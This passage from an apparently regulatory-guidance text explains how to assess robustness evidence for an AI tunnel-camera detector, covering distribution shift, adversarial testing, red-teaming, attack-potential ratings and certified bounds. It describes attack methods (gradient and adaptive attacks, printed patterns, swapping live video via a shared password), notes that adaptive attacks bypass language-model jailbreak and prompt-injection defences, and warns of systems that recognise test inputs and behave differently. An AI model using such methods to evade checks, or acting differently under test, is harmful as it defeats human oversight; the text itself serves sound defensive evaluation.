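Training on the test corruptions weakens the evidence further. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how models handle new corruptions. Such training can still improve a product. In GRAPE-Bench, training a model on synthetic corruptions raised its accuracy on real videos from 76.7% to 81.1%. But with a higher learning rate and longer training, accuracy rose to 87.4% on synthetic validation data and fell to 75.0% on real videos. The company may train its detector on simulated water, but it should then test with real water, or at least with a simulation that its developers have not used.

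### Simulating rare failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in a few hundred altered clips. The company may want to know how often a random combination of drops, soot and headlight glare hides a stopped vehicle. To show that this happens in no more than one scene in a million, ordinary random simulation would need about 3 million scenes without a miss.

ISO/IEC suggest methods from reliability engineering, including multi-level splitting, which approaches the rare failure in steps. In the tunnel, it could work as follows:

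1. The company generates 1,000 random scenes and records how close the detector came to missing the vehicle in each, for example from its confidence score.
2. It keeps the 100 scenes with the lowest scores.
3. It makes random variations of these until it again has 1,000 scenes, all at least as difficult as the easiest of the 100. The variations must follow the frequencies in the original simulation.
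4. It repeats the selection until a tenth of the scenes are actual misses.

Each selection keeps a tenth of the scenes. If the company reaches actual misses at the sixth selection, it estimates the probability of a miss at 0.1⁶, or one in a million, using roughly 6,000 scenes. In practice, it would need several times as many, because it has to change the copies repeatedly before they differ enough from each other.

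The method also produces examples of the failures, which developers can study. But it gives an estimate, not a guarantee, as ISO/IEC acknowledge. If a pattern of glare causes sudden misses without first lowering the confidence score, the selection may never find it, and the estimate will be too low. The result also depends on how often the simulator produces soot and glare. If the company underestimates how often soot occurs by a factor of ten, the failure rate in a real tunnel could be far above one in a million, however many scenes the company simulates.

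### Guarantees for a limited shift

Statistical theory offers guarantees that hold for any shift up to a stated size. One common measure of size is total variation distance, which for a changed mix of conditions is half the sum of the changes in the shares. Between tunnels A and B, it is

½ × (30 + 22 + 8) = 30 percentage points

The miss rate can rise by at most this distance, so the guarantee for tunnel B is a miss rate of no more than 0.95% + 30%, or about 31%. The actual rate is 2.4%. The guarantee is correct but useless, because it allows for the detector missing every additional wet-lens and smoke event.

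Another kind of guarantee assumes a limit on how much more common any type of event becomes. If no type becomes more than twice as common as in tunnel A, the miss rate at most doubles, to 1.9%, and the company's promise of 2% still holds. Smoke is five times as common in tunnel B, so the guarantee there is only that the miss rate is at most 4.75%. The company also cannot know the true rate of 0.95%, so it would have to use an upper confidence bound instead.

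Such a guarantee is useful if the company can state its condition in terms that a customer can check. A tunnel operator can count how many stops happen in smoke or with a wet lens, but no such count can show whether all the images in a new tunnel are statistically close to the test images. The guarantee also does not cover anything absent from the test. If the company tested no clips with smoke, any smoke in a real tunnel is infinitely more common than in the test, which exceeds any finite limit on the increase.

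Other guarantees are based on how much the inputs themselves change, so slightly blurring every image counts as a small shift. These guarantees depend on a limit on how quickly the model's errors can grow as an image changes, which is hard to establish for a large network. The size of the shift may also be a poor guide to how a tunnel affects the model's errors. A thin film of water can alter every pixel slightly without doing harm, while a single drop can hide a distant motorcycle.

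### Conditions that nobody listed

The company can't easily extend a good result from one condition to another. *CrowdCC* measured how 23 kinds of corruption affected a range of models and datasets. The effects had a correlation of 0.80 or more in only eight of the 253 pairs of corruptions. A detector that copes with water may therefore still fail with soot or dropped frames.

The company also cannot test every combination of conditions. Ten conditions at three strengths each already give 405 combinations of two conditions, and testing each with a few hundred clips would take more than 100,000 clips. The company has to use its risk analysis to choose which combinations to test.

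ISO/IEC recommend that a provider start from the operating domain and break it down into conditions such as lighting and weather, and also collect failures from the field to find kinds of perturbation that nobody had thought of. Before the first sale, the company has little field data, but it can run a trial in a few tunnels without connecting the alarms to the control room, and ask operators what made their older cameras fail.

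The list will still have gaps. A new type of headlight might flicker in step with the camera's shutter, or a haulage firm might cover its trailers with reflective film. If the company never tested for these, its wet-lens result and simulations provide no evidence about them, and it cannot estimate how many such conditions remain. The test report should name every condition the company tested and at what strengths, and an assessor should not accept a general statement that the system is robust to changing conditions.

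## Adversarial testing and red-teaming

An attacker who wants an AI system to fail will look for a condition that the provider did not test. Article 15(5) of the Act covers such attacks, and a provider can produce evidence about them only by searching for such conditions itself or paying others to do so.

In adversarial testing, a program computes worst-case inputs for a model, for example by altering an image step by step until a detector no longer finds the vehicle in it. The result is a failure rate under precisely defined conditions. In red-teaming, people or automated tools try to make the whole system fail by any route the rules of the exercise allow, including through its cameras, network and operators, and they list the weaknesses they find. A company needs both, because a model that resists altered images is of little use if an outsider can replace the live video with a recording.

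### What a threat model states

Neither kind of result means much without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they have. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists what an attacker might know: the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, and any randomness in the system. If the weights are secret, the threat model should also state whether the attacker can query the model and how much of the output they see. Researchers often use "white-box" for full access and "black-box" for access to outputs only, but the meanings of these labels vary, so it is safer to list the attacker's knowledge and access in full.

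Athalye and colleagues recommend always assuming that an attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. Keeping these details secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can develop adversarial examples on a substitute model. ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, explains that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another with a different architecture or different training data.

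The permitted change is usually a maximum distance between the original image x and the altered image x′:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The distance between the original image and the altered one can be the number of pixels that change, the overall size of the change, or the largest change to any single pixel. The choice determines which attacks count. A sticker on a van changes a few pixels a lot, so a limit on the largest change excludes it, however small the sticker is.

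The tunnel company writes this threat model for its digital test:

| Element | Tunnel company's choice |
|---|---|
| Goal | Hide a stopped vehicle from the detector |
| Knowledge | Full access to the software and model weights |
| Permitted change | Each pixel's brightness by at most 4 of 255 levels |
| Resources | No artificial limit on computing power |

The last row follows Athalye and colleagues, who point out that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a model more robust.

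### How a program searches for failures

With full access to the model, a program can use its gradient, which indicates for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the model's error. A gradient-based test changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error, then reduces any change that exceeds the limit. The fast gradient sign method does this once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats it many times in smaller steps, which takes longer but usually finds more failures.

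A query-based test needs only the model's outputs. It might change part of an image at random, keep the change if the model's confidence in the correct answer falls, and try again. Other versions estimate the gradient from many queries. Query-based tests are often slower than tests that use the model's own gradient, but they can succeed where something in the system makes that gradient useless.

### What a failed search shows

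The tunnel company runs its digital test on 1,000 held-out images, each showing a stopped vehicle that the detector finds in the unaltered image. A quick gradient-based attack hides the vehicle in 120 of them, so 88% survive. But the company's software compresses every image before analysing it, and the rounding in that step blocks the gradient. When an outside specialist adapts the attack to the compression step and adds three other attacks, only 59% of the images survive.

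The detector was equally robust in both tests. An altered image that makes the detector miss a vehicle proves a weakness, because anyone can run the image through the detector and see the miss. If the detector still finds the vehicle, this shows only that these attacks, with this much effort, failed on that image. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

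The share of images that survive is therefore an upper bound on robustness:

true share that no permitted change can defeat ≤ 59% ≤ 88%

More effort can lower the bound but never raise it. A lower bound has to come from a mathematical certificate.

A confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of attack. With 880 of 1,000 images surviving the weak attack, the company could correctly calculate, at 95% confidence, that at least 86% of similar images would survive that same attack. The sampling error is about 2 percentage points, whereas changing the attack moved the result by 29.

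How the company combines the results of several attacks also matters. The strongest of the specialist's four attacks leaves 64% of the images intact when used alone. An attacker can try all four on every image, so an image should count as surviving only if every attack fails on it. This gives the 59% figure. Athalye and colleagues recommend this method over reporting the result of the most successful single attack.

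### Published defences that failed

Researchers have repeatedly overestimated the robustness of their own models in the same way. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, whose developers claimed, without mathematical proof, that they could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", which stopped gradient-based searches from finding adversarial examples but did not remove those examples. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat models set in the original papers.

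One of these defences converted each pixel's brightness into a row of on-off values, which blocks the gradient. The original paper reported 80% accuracy under attack when this defence was combined with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone did better, at 47%, and they could not disprove its developers' claims, so the re-evaluation did not show that every defence fails.

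By 2020, most researchers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a specific defence, but the tests were still too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 defences they studied, although nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. These papers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The researchers behind 12 of the defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those behind the other did not reply.

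Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result does not mean that all defences of the time were weak. However, they chose the defences before knowing the results and reported every one. They needed only familiar techniques, adapted to each defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass language models' defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections are instructions planted in the material a model processes.

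For an assessor, the most worrying fact is that the developers of the defences ran the failed tests themselves. They had full access and published their work for experts to examine, but still missed attacks that outsiders found with known tools. Under internal control, the tunnel company also tests its own system, and it has a product to sell. Its digital test is much stronger evidence if someone outside the development team designs the attacks, with full access to the system and a reason to succeed.

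### Standard suites as a minimum

Part of the trouble was that researchers had to tune each attack by hand. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard suite called AutoAttack to remove that step. They had found three common faults in tests that used PGD:

- **Fixed step size.** The size of each change strongly affects the result, and a poor choice can make a model look robust.
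- **Sensitivity to scale.** If a model's internal scores are very large, the computed gradient can shrink to zero. Dividing all the scores of one published model by a constant left its decisions unchanged but made the attack far more effective.
- **Lack of variety.** Most papers relied on PGD or weaker versions of it, so whatever blocked one attack blocked them all.

AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, another gradient-based attack and a query-based one. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Using a version that needs slightly more computation, they measured lower robustness than the papers had reported in every case but one. For 13 models, accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points lower than reported.

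A standard suite is useful to an assessor because a provider cannot weaken it through careless tuning, and because it makes different providers' results easier to compare. But Croce and Hein offer it only as a minimal test. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, reflects this limit. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the ranking lists both each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy figure, which can come from another attack.

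An assessor can also look for signs that a search was too weak. Athalye and colleagues name five:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Some images survive even when the attack may change them without limit.
- Random changes defeat images that the gradient-based attack could not.
- A larger permitted change does not produce more failures.

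The defence with the on-off values showed the second sign in its own paper. Attacks prepared on a different model cut its accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger attack with full access cut it only to 80%. Any of these signs is good reason to reject a result, but their absence is much less informative. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating the list as a conclusive test, because it does not describe every case of obfuscated gradients.

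### The measure in the draft international standard

Tamponi and colleagues expected Part 3 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series to cover methods for assessing adversarial robustness. The draft, DIS 24029-3, covers the subject in a two-sentence closing clause. A provider can measure the share of inputs that the model misclassifies under a fixed maximum perturbation, using methods such as the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent to create the perturbations.

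The clause defines the right quantity to measure but gives poor guidance on how to measure it. It does not require a minimum number of steps, a query-based attack or any adaptation to the system, so a provider could follow it using the single-step method alone.

Because providers set their own threshold under the draft, whether a system passes can depend on the choice of attack. If the tunnel company set its threshold at a 15% failure rate, the detector would pass under the weak attack (12%) and fail under the stronger one (41%). Providers therefore have an incentive to choose a weak attack. To remove it, the test plan should name a standard suite as the minimum, require an outsider to adapt further attacks to the system, and count as a failure every image on which any attack succeeds.

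ISO/IEC classifies resistance to adversarial examples as a kind of robustness, but the results of adversarial testing belong with the company's evidence under Article 15(5), which covers cybersecurity, not Article 15(4), which covers robustness.

### Digital and physical attacks

The company's 59% figure comes from a digital attack, which changes the image after the camera has recorded it. An attacker would have to break into the video network to do this in a working tunnel. Somebody with that access could more easily freeze the picture or block the alarm, so conventional network security matters more here than the detector's resistance to faint noise.

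A physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera, and anyone with a van and a printer could attempt one. The digital result of 59% is a poor guide to resistance to printed patterns and does not bound it in either direction. The digital test may overstate the danger because the attack only has to fool the detector on one image, while a vehicle in a tunnel stays in view for many seconds and a physical attack has to work from frame to frame. The test may also understate the danger, because a printed pattern can change pixels by far more than 4 levels.

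Digital tests are still useful because they require few enough resources to run on 1,000 images and can reveal that a model depends on fragile details. They can also help testers design physical attacks. A program can search for one pattern that works on average across many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, and the testers can print the most promising result.

Suppose the company tests the detector in a closed tunnel by stopping a van 20 times with an ordinary advertisement on it and 20 times with the printed pattern. The detector raises the alarm at all 20 stops with the advertisement but at only 14 with the pattern. The advertisement is a control, since any large print might have confused the detector. The six misses show a weakness that matters in practice. If the detector had missed none, the company would have learned only that this pattern did not work on this van.

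For the tunnel system, an assessor should give physical tests more weight than digital ones. Digital tests would deserve more weight for software that screens uploaded documents, because its users control every pixel they submit.

### Red-teaming the whole system

ETSI's report covers only the machine-learning component and notes that testers must also examine how the component works with the rest of the system. Many of the tunnel system's weaknesses could be there. The company hires two specialists for ten working days and lets them try anything that doesn't endanger drivers. They report two problems:

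- A strong lamp aimed at a camera makes the picture unusable. The system sends the warning it should, but the operators have muted that warning because wet lenses trigger it every day.
- A maintenance account with a shared password lets them replace live video with a recording of an empty lane.

No test on images could have found either problem. The first also undermines the company's evidence on robustness, because the company relies on the same muted warning as a fallback when the lens has too much water on it.

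The specialists need freedom, but they also need a written plan. Better Regulation's *Content of the red team test plan* (2023), a copy of draft rules on such plans, requires the plan to list the permitted and forbidden tactics and the measures to control risk during the test. For each scenario, the plan must also list the simulated attacker, that attacker's motives and goals, and the target systems. Motive matters in the tunnel case because few drivers would want to hide their own stopped van from a safety system, but a blackmailer might want to show that the tunnel operator has lost control. They might prefer to flood the control room with false alarms, and a test for hidden vehicles would not reveal that weakness.

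Red-teaming does not produce a failure rate, because the attacks that specialists think of are not a random sample of all possible attacks. Two findings in ten days, for example, give no estimate of how many weaknesses remain. Automated tools can try far more variations than people can, but mostly within the kinds of attack their designers had in mind. A report of no weaknesses is some evidence of robustness if it comes from a skilled team with good access, but very little if the team spent two days with a user manual. An assessor can tell the difference only if the report describes the team's skill, access and time spent.

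### What the draft cybersecurity standard covers

The European draft standard on this subject is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), which went to public enquiry in May 2026 and does not yet give a presumption of conformity. It deals with the threats in Article 15(5), and its stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal.

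Clause 11, on verification and testing, has separate parts on data poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and combined and red-team testing. The part on adversarial testing includes which attacks are relevant, how to design and run the tests, and what the attacker is assumed to know. The clause also covers the points in a system's life that trigger testing and ends with acceptance criteria.

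This structure reflects the lessons of the failed defences better than the two sentences in DIS 24029-3, because it explicitly covers attacker knowledge and the choice of attacks. However, the acceptance criteria for all these kinds of test and all kinds of high-risk system take up less than a page, so they are unlikely to include figures the tunnel company could use to decide whether 59% is enough.

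In the standard's introduction, CEN-CENELEC state that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. They also allow a provider to use another measure where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies this in its technical documentation. An assessor should rarely accept this reason for omitting adaptive attacks on an image model, because Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known tools to carry them out.

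The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation", which might exclude a large printed pattern. Its definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A company that tested only small pixel changes would therefore have missed some of the attacks the draft covers.

### How much effort is enough

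The draft's headings do not specify how long or how hard a tester should search. Security evaluators have faced this question for decades with products such as smart cards. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating IT security, they rate each attack by the capability an attacker needs to carry it out, known as its attack potential. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 18045:2026* (2026) is the current European edition of the evaluation method.

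BSI's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, a proposal for a new international standard, explains how to rate an attack. Evaluators add up points for five things the attack requires: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access, and equipment. The total places the attack at one of four levels, from Basic to High. Evaluators can then set aside attacks rated above the level at which they are assessing the product.

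With invented points, two attacks on the tunnel system might compare as follows:

| Factor | Dazzling a camera with a lamp | Printed pattern designed with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 3 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 | 7 |
| Opportunity | 2 | 3 |
| Equipment | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **20** |

If the system had to resist attacks of up to 12 points, the company would have to deal with the lamp but could leave the pattern for later. "Enough effort" would mean a search covering the known attacks up to that total. This is more useful than a number of days because it connects the test to the attackers the system is likely to face.

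The existing ratings do not suit AI well. According to the BSI proposal, the general table contains nothing specific to deep learning, and its four levels do not match the three assurance levels in EU cybersecurity law. Evaluators also have too much to read. From 2022 to 2024, about 2,750 research papers had "adversarial attacks" in their titles, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. The proposal would express the five factors in terms that AI researchers use, such as computing time, the number of queries and how visible the change is. It would also match the attacks to the risk:

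| Risk to users | Attacks to concentrate on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Black-box attacks that need little knowledge | Image recognition for uncritical personal use |
| Significant | Physical attacks that have worked in the real world | Automated shop checkout |
| High | White-box attacks, including digital ones adapted to real camera views and lighting | Object detection for self-driving cars |

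Missing a vehicle in a tunnel can lead to deaths, so the company's detector belongs in the last row. The proposal covers video surveillance, so it suits the tunnel cameras well. However, the document will take time to finish, as work began in September 2025 and DIN's project page lists it as a working draft.

Attack potential also has weaknesses that better tables won't remove. Evaluators can rate only attacks they know about, so a failed search still gives only an upper bound. Ratings can also fall quickly. If somebody leaked the tunnel model and published a ready-made pattern, other attackers would no longer need the time, expertise or inside knowledge. The pattern's total would drop from 20 points to 4, although nothing in the tunnel had changed.

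Athalye and colleagues object to limits on the attacker's computing power. A rating can count computing time as a factor without contradicting them if it reflects only large differences. An attack that needs a month on a supercomputer is out of reach for most people, but making an attack take ten seconds instead of one protects nobody. Of the five factors, prEN 18282 gives only attacker knowledge its own heading, so a provider that follows the draft would do well to record the other four too.

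### A usable test report

An assessor who receives only the figure of 59% cannot tell whether it came from an afternoon's work or a serious attempt. The tunnel company's report should contain at least the following:

| Item | Tunnel company's entry |
|---|---|
| System version | The version for sale, with its compression step and alarm settings |
| Access | Full access for digital attacks, a van in a closed tunnel for physical ones, and the agreed starting access for the red team |
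| Budget | Up to 200 steps per gradient-based attack and 5,000 queries per image; two red-team specialists for ten days |
| Attacks tried | Every attack, including those that failed, and how the testers adapted each one |
| Stopping rule | Stop when doubling the steps defeats no more than 10 further images |
| Failures | 410 of 1,000 images, 6 of 20 staged stops, and 2 weaknesses in the wider system |
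| Fixes | Retraining, individual maintenance passwords, and a warning that operators cannot mute |
| Retests | New attacks on the retrained detector, and a second visit by the red team |

The stopping rule prevents the company from ending the search as soon as the result looks acceptable. In the digital test, 600 images withstood the attacks after 100 steps and 590 after 200, so the testers stopped. Longer runs of the same attacks would probably break few more images, though a different attack might break many. Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack by its number of steps, because its progress often levels off early. ETSI likewise advises against relying only on coverage metrics, which measure how much of a neural network's internal activity the tests have triggered.

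A provider can most easily mislead itself when retesting. The company could train its detector on the 410 altered images, run the same images again and find that the detector now classifies nearly all of them correctly. That would show only that the detector had learned those images. ETSI adds that testers must make sure nobody has designed the system to recognise test examples and treat them differently from normal inputs.

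After the company retrains the detector, the specialist has to redesign the attacks with knowledge of the fix. Tramèr and colleagues found that models trained against a weak attack often fail against a stronger one, and that combining a new defence with adversarial training was sometimes less robust than adversarial training alone. The company also has to repeat its tests with new clips of ordinary and wet-lens footage, because a detector that has learned to ignore printed patterns might also have learned to ignore some vans.

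## Certified robustness bounds

The tunnel company's digital test put an upper limit of 59% on the detector's robustness to small pixel changes. A certified bound can give a lower limit, because it proves that no perturbation within a stated set changes the model's output on a given input.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form. For a network Φ, a set X of permitted inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, a verifier tries to prove that

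Φ(x′) ∉ S for every x′ in X

For one tunnel image, X contains every version whose pixel values differ from the original by at most 4 of 255 levels, and S contains every output in which the detector misses the vehicle. A certificate covers every member of X, whereas an attack tries only some of them. No computer could check them all one by one, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With up to nine options for each value, the number of permitted versions has more than 140,000 digits.

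A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or no verdict. A sound verifier never certifies an input if a permitted change to it can make the network fail. A complete verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. Verification is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case quickly, so verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

### Bound propagation on a two-neuron network

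The leading verifiers calculate how low and how high each neuron's output can go, layer by layer. A toy network with two neurons shows how this works. Let a and b be the changes to two pixel values, each between −1 and 1. The network calculates

u = max(0, a + b)

v = max(0, a − b)

score = 2.5 − u − v

and detects the vehicle if the score is positive. On the unaltered image, a and b are zero and the score is 2.5. The verifier has to prove that the score stays positive for every permitted a and b.

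Interval arithmetic bounds a + b between −2 and 2, so u lies between 0 and 2, as does v. The score is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, which doesn't certify robustness because it is negative. This bound is too pessimistic because u and v cannot both be 2, since u = 2 requires b = 1 and v = 2 requires b = −1.

**Linear bounds.** The CROWN method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. The function max(0, z) has a kink at zero, so CROWN replaces it with a straight line that never lies below it. For z between −2 and 2, this line is 1 + z/2, which gives

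u + v ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2 + 1 + (a − b)/2 = 2 + a ≤ 3

The b cancels out, and the score is at least −0.5. This is closer, but it still proves nothing.

**Branch and bound.** The remaining error comes from the kinks, so the verifier splits the problem there and treats each side separately.

| Case | What the verifier knows | Highest u + v | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b ≤ 0 | u = 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
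| a + b ≥ 0 and a − b ≤ 0 | v = 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| a + b ≥ 0 and a − b ≥ 0 | u + v = 2a | 2 | 0.5 |

The three cases cover every permitted change, and the score is positive in all of them, so the proof is complete. If the constant in the score were 1.9 instead of 2.5, the verifier would find a real failure at a = 1 and b = 0, where the score would be −0.1.

Splitting k neurons can create up to 2^k cases, which is why large networks are hard to verify. Neurons whose input cannot change sign need no split, and good linear bounds settle many cases early. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which automatically tightens its linear bounds, uses the conditions from each split to tighten them further, and runs most of this computation on graphics processors.

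### A cheaper check

Some networks allow a much faster check based on a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how much the score can change per unit of distance. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input. If the score is positive, no perturbation smaller than the score divided by K can reduce it to zero.

The toy network has K = 2, so its certified radius is 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25. The most extreme permitted changes, such as a = 1 and b = 1, are about 1.41 away. The quick check therefore does not cover them, although branch and bound proved that the network withstands them.

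The usual way to obtain K for a deep network is to multiply the limits of all its layers, but the result is often far too large to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this with a network designed as a whole so that K is at most 1. The network has to be designed this way from the start, so the tunnel company could not apply the method to its finished detector.

### Randomised smoothing

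Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Their method turns a model into a smoothed model, which gives whatever answer the original gives most often on noisy copies of the input. For a tunnel image, certification works as follows:

1. The company makes 100,000 copies of the image and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every value.
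2. It runs the detector on each copy and counts how often the detector finds the vehicle.
3. It calculates p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that the detector finds the vehicle in a noisy copy.
4. If p is above one half, it certifies the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, not a network, and Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The method works because moving the image by a distance d also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and for small d the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which detector would suffer most from the move, given only that it finds the vehicle with probability p. That worst-case detector has a flat boundary between its two answers, at right angles to the move. Its probability of finding the vehicle falls to

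Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Every other detector with the same p does at least as well. They also proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius.

Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the detector finds the vehicle in 99,000 of the 100,000 copies. At an error rate of 0.001, p is about 0.989 and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.29, so

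R = 0.25 × 2.29 ≈ 0.57

This radius would allow a single value to change by about 145 of 255 levels. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, it allows much less:

0.57 ÷ √150,528 × 255 ≈ 0.37 levels per value

The company's threat model allows each value to change by up to 4 levels, which corresponds to a distance of about 6.1. Even if the detector found the vehicle in all 100,000 copies, R would be only about 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 1.6 for R to reach that distance. Cohen and colleagues found that more noise reduced accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

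#### Deploying the smoothed model

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model. If the company certifies that model but ships the original detector because it is faster, the guarantee does not cover the product.

The smoothed model must run many times for each answer. On ImageNet, a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the model abstained on 12% of images because the counts for the top two classes were too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to force abstentions even within the certified radius. The tunnel company would therefore have to decide whether an abstention raises an alarm. If it doesn't, an attacker can hide a vehicle by forcing an abstention, but if it always does, the system could easily exceed its limit of one false alarm per tunnel per week.

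Unlike bound propagation, smoothing also has a small chance of random error. At an error rate of 0.001 per image, up to one in 1,000 certificates may be wrong on average.

Later work has made smoothing more accurate by removing the noise from each copy before the model classifies it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models, which many image generators use, as highly effective for this step. If the company used one, it would have to ship the diffusion model as part of the certified system.

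### Combining certificates with attacks

Suppose a verifier certifies 47% of the 1,000 tunnel images under the threat model of the digital test. The two results divide the images into three groups:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Certified against every permitted change | 470 |
| Survived every attack, but not certified | 120 |
| Defeated by at least one attack | 410 |

The share of these images that truly withstand every permitted change therefore lies between two known figures:

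47% ≤ robust accuracy ≤ 59%

Neither method shows whether the remaining 12% of images would withstand every permitted change. More computing time might prove that some would, and a better attack might succeed on others. If the company had claimed that at least 45% of the images would withstand any permitted change, the certificates would confirm it, but a claim of 50% would remain open.

The two figures form a valid range only if they refer to the same images, software version and threat model. The specialist's attacks went through the detector's compression step, so a verifier that examined only the network after compression would certify a different set of changes. To match the attacks, the verifier would have to include the compression in its calculation or cover everything that compression could produce from the permitted changes. If an image is both certified and defeated, one of the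 tests contains a mistake.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy with the share of inputs that survived attacks. The survival figure is higher in every row, by up to 30 percentage points. This comparison is a reasonable check for gross errors, but an assessor could not use the two figures as lower and upper limits, because they rest on different limits on changes to the input and count different inputs. The attacks could change each feature by a fixed amount, while the certificates limited the overall distance. The survival figure also counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

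A benchmark in the 2026 competition provides a better example. Its designer trained networks to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The table shows two networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with pixel values changed by at most 2 of 255 levels. The upper end of the range includes both certified and undecided images.

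| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |

The wide network has the lower certified accuracy of the two but may be more robust. An assessor who compared only certified accuracies would favour the network that is easier to verify.

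### From tested images to the operating domain

Each certificate covers one image and its permitted variations. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on formal methods for neural networks, states that such a guarantee does not extend to other samples in the dataset (ISO/IEC, 2023). The 470 certificates therefore provide no guarantee for new images of vehicles stopped in tunnels.

Certified accuracy over the whole operating domain is a statistical estimate, subject to sampling error like any other test on held-out data. If the 1,000 images are a random and independent sample, the 95% lower confidence bound on the certified share is about 44%, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the share that survives the attacks is about 62%. The mathematical proof for each image does not correct for a biased sample.

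With a fast enough method, the company could also check every new image while the system runs. This would show whether an answer is stable, but not whether it is correct. If a detector misses a motorcycle, it may still miss it after every permitted change, and the check would then certify the wrong answer that the lane is empty.

A certificate for a single image also does not certify the alarm, because whether the alarm comes within 10 seconds depends on many frames and on the software that combines them.

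### Whether the certified changes match the hazard

Smoke and water change an image far more than most certificates allow. Suppose drops cover 20% of a 224 by 224 image and change each value there by only 20 levels. The total distance is

20 ÷ 255 × √(0.2 × 150,528) ≈ 13.6

or about 24 times the certified radius of 0.57. The certificate therefore gives no support to the wet-lens claim. It also does not cover a printed pattern on a van.

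A verifier can work with more realistic changes if someone can describe them mathematically. ISO/IEC give the example of rotating an image of a car by up to 5 degrees. For the tunnel, the company could model a failing lamp as a uniform dimming of the image by up to 30%. The verifier would then cover one varying quantity instead of 150,528, and the result would be relevant to robustness under Article 15(4). A certificate against arbitrary small pixel changes is mainly evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks under Article 15(5).

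Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition show the current state of this approach. One covers camera movements in indoor scenes, but only over tiny ranges, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The other connects an image generator to a classifier of handwritten digits, so that a proof covers every slanted digit the generator can produce within a stated range. How well such a proof applies to real images depends on how realistic the generator is, so a certificate of robustness to simulated water drops would need the same comparison with real drops that the company's synthetic tests need.

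### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

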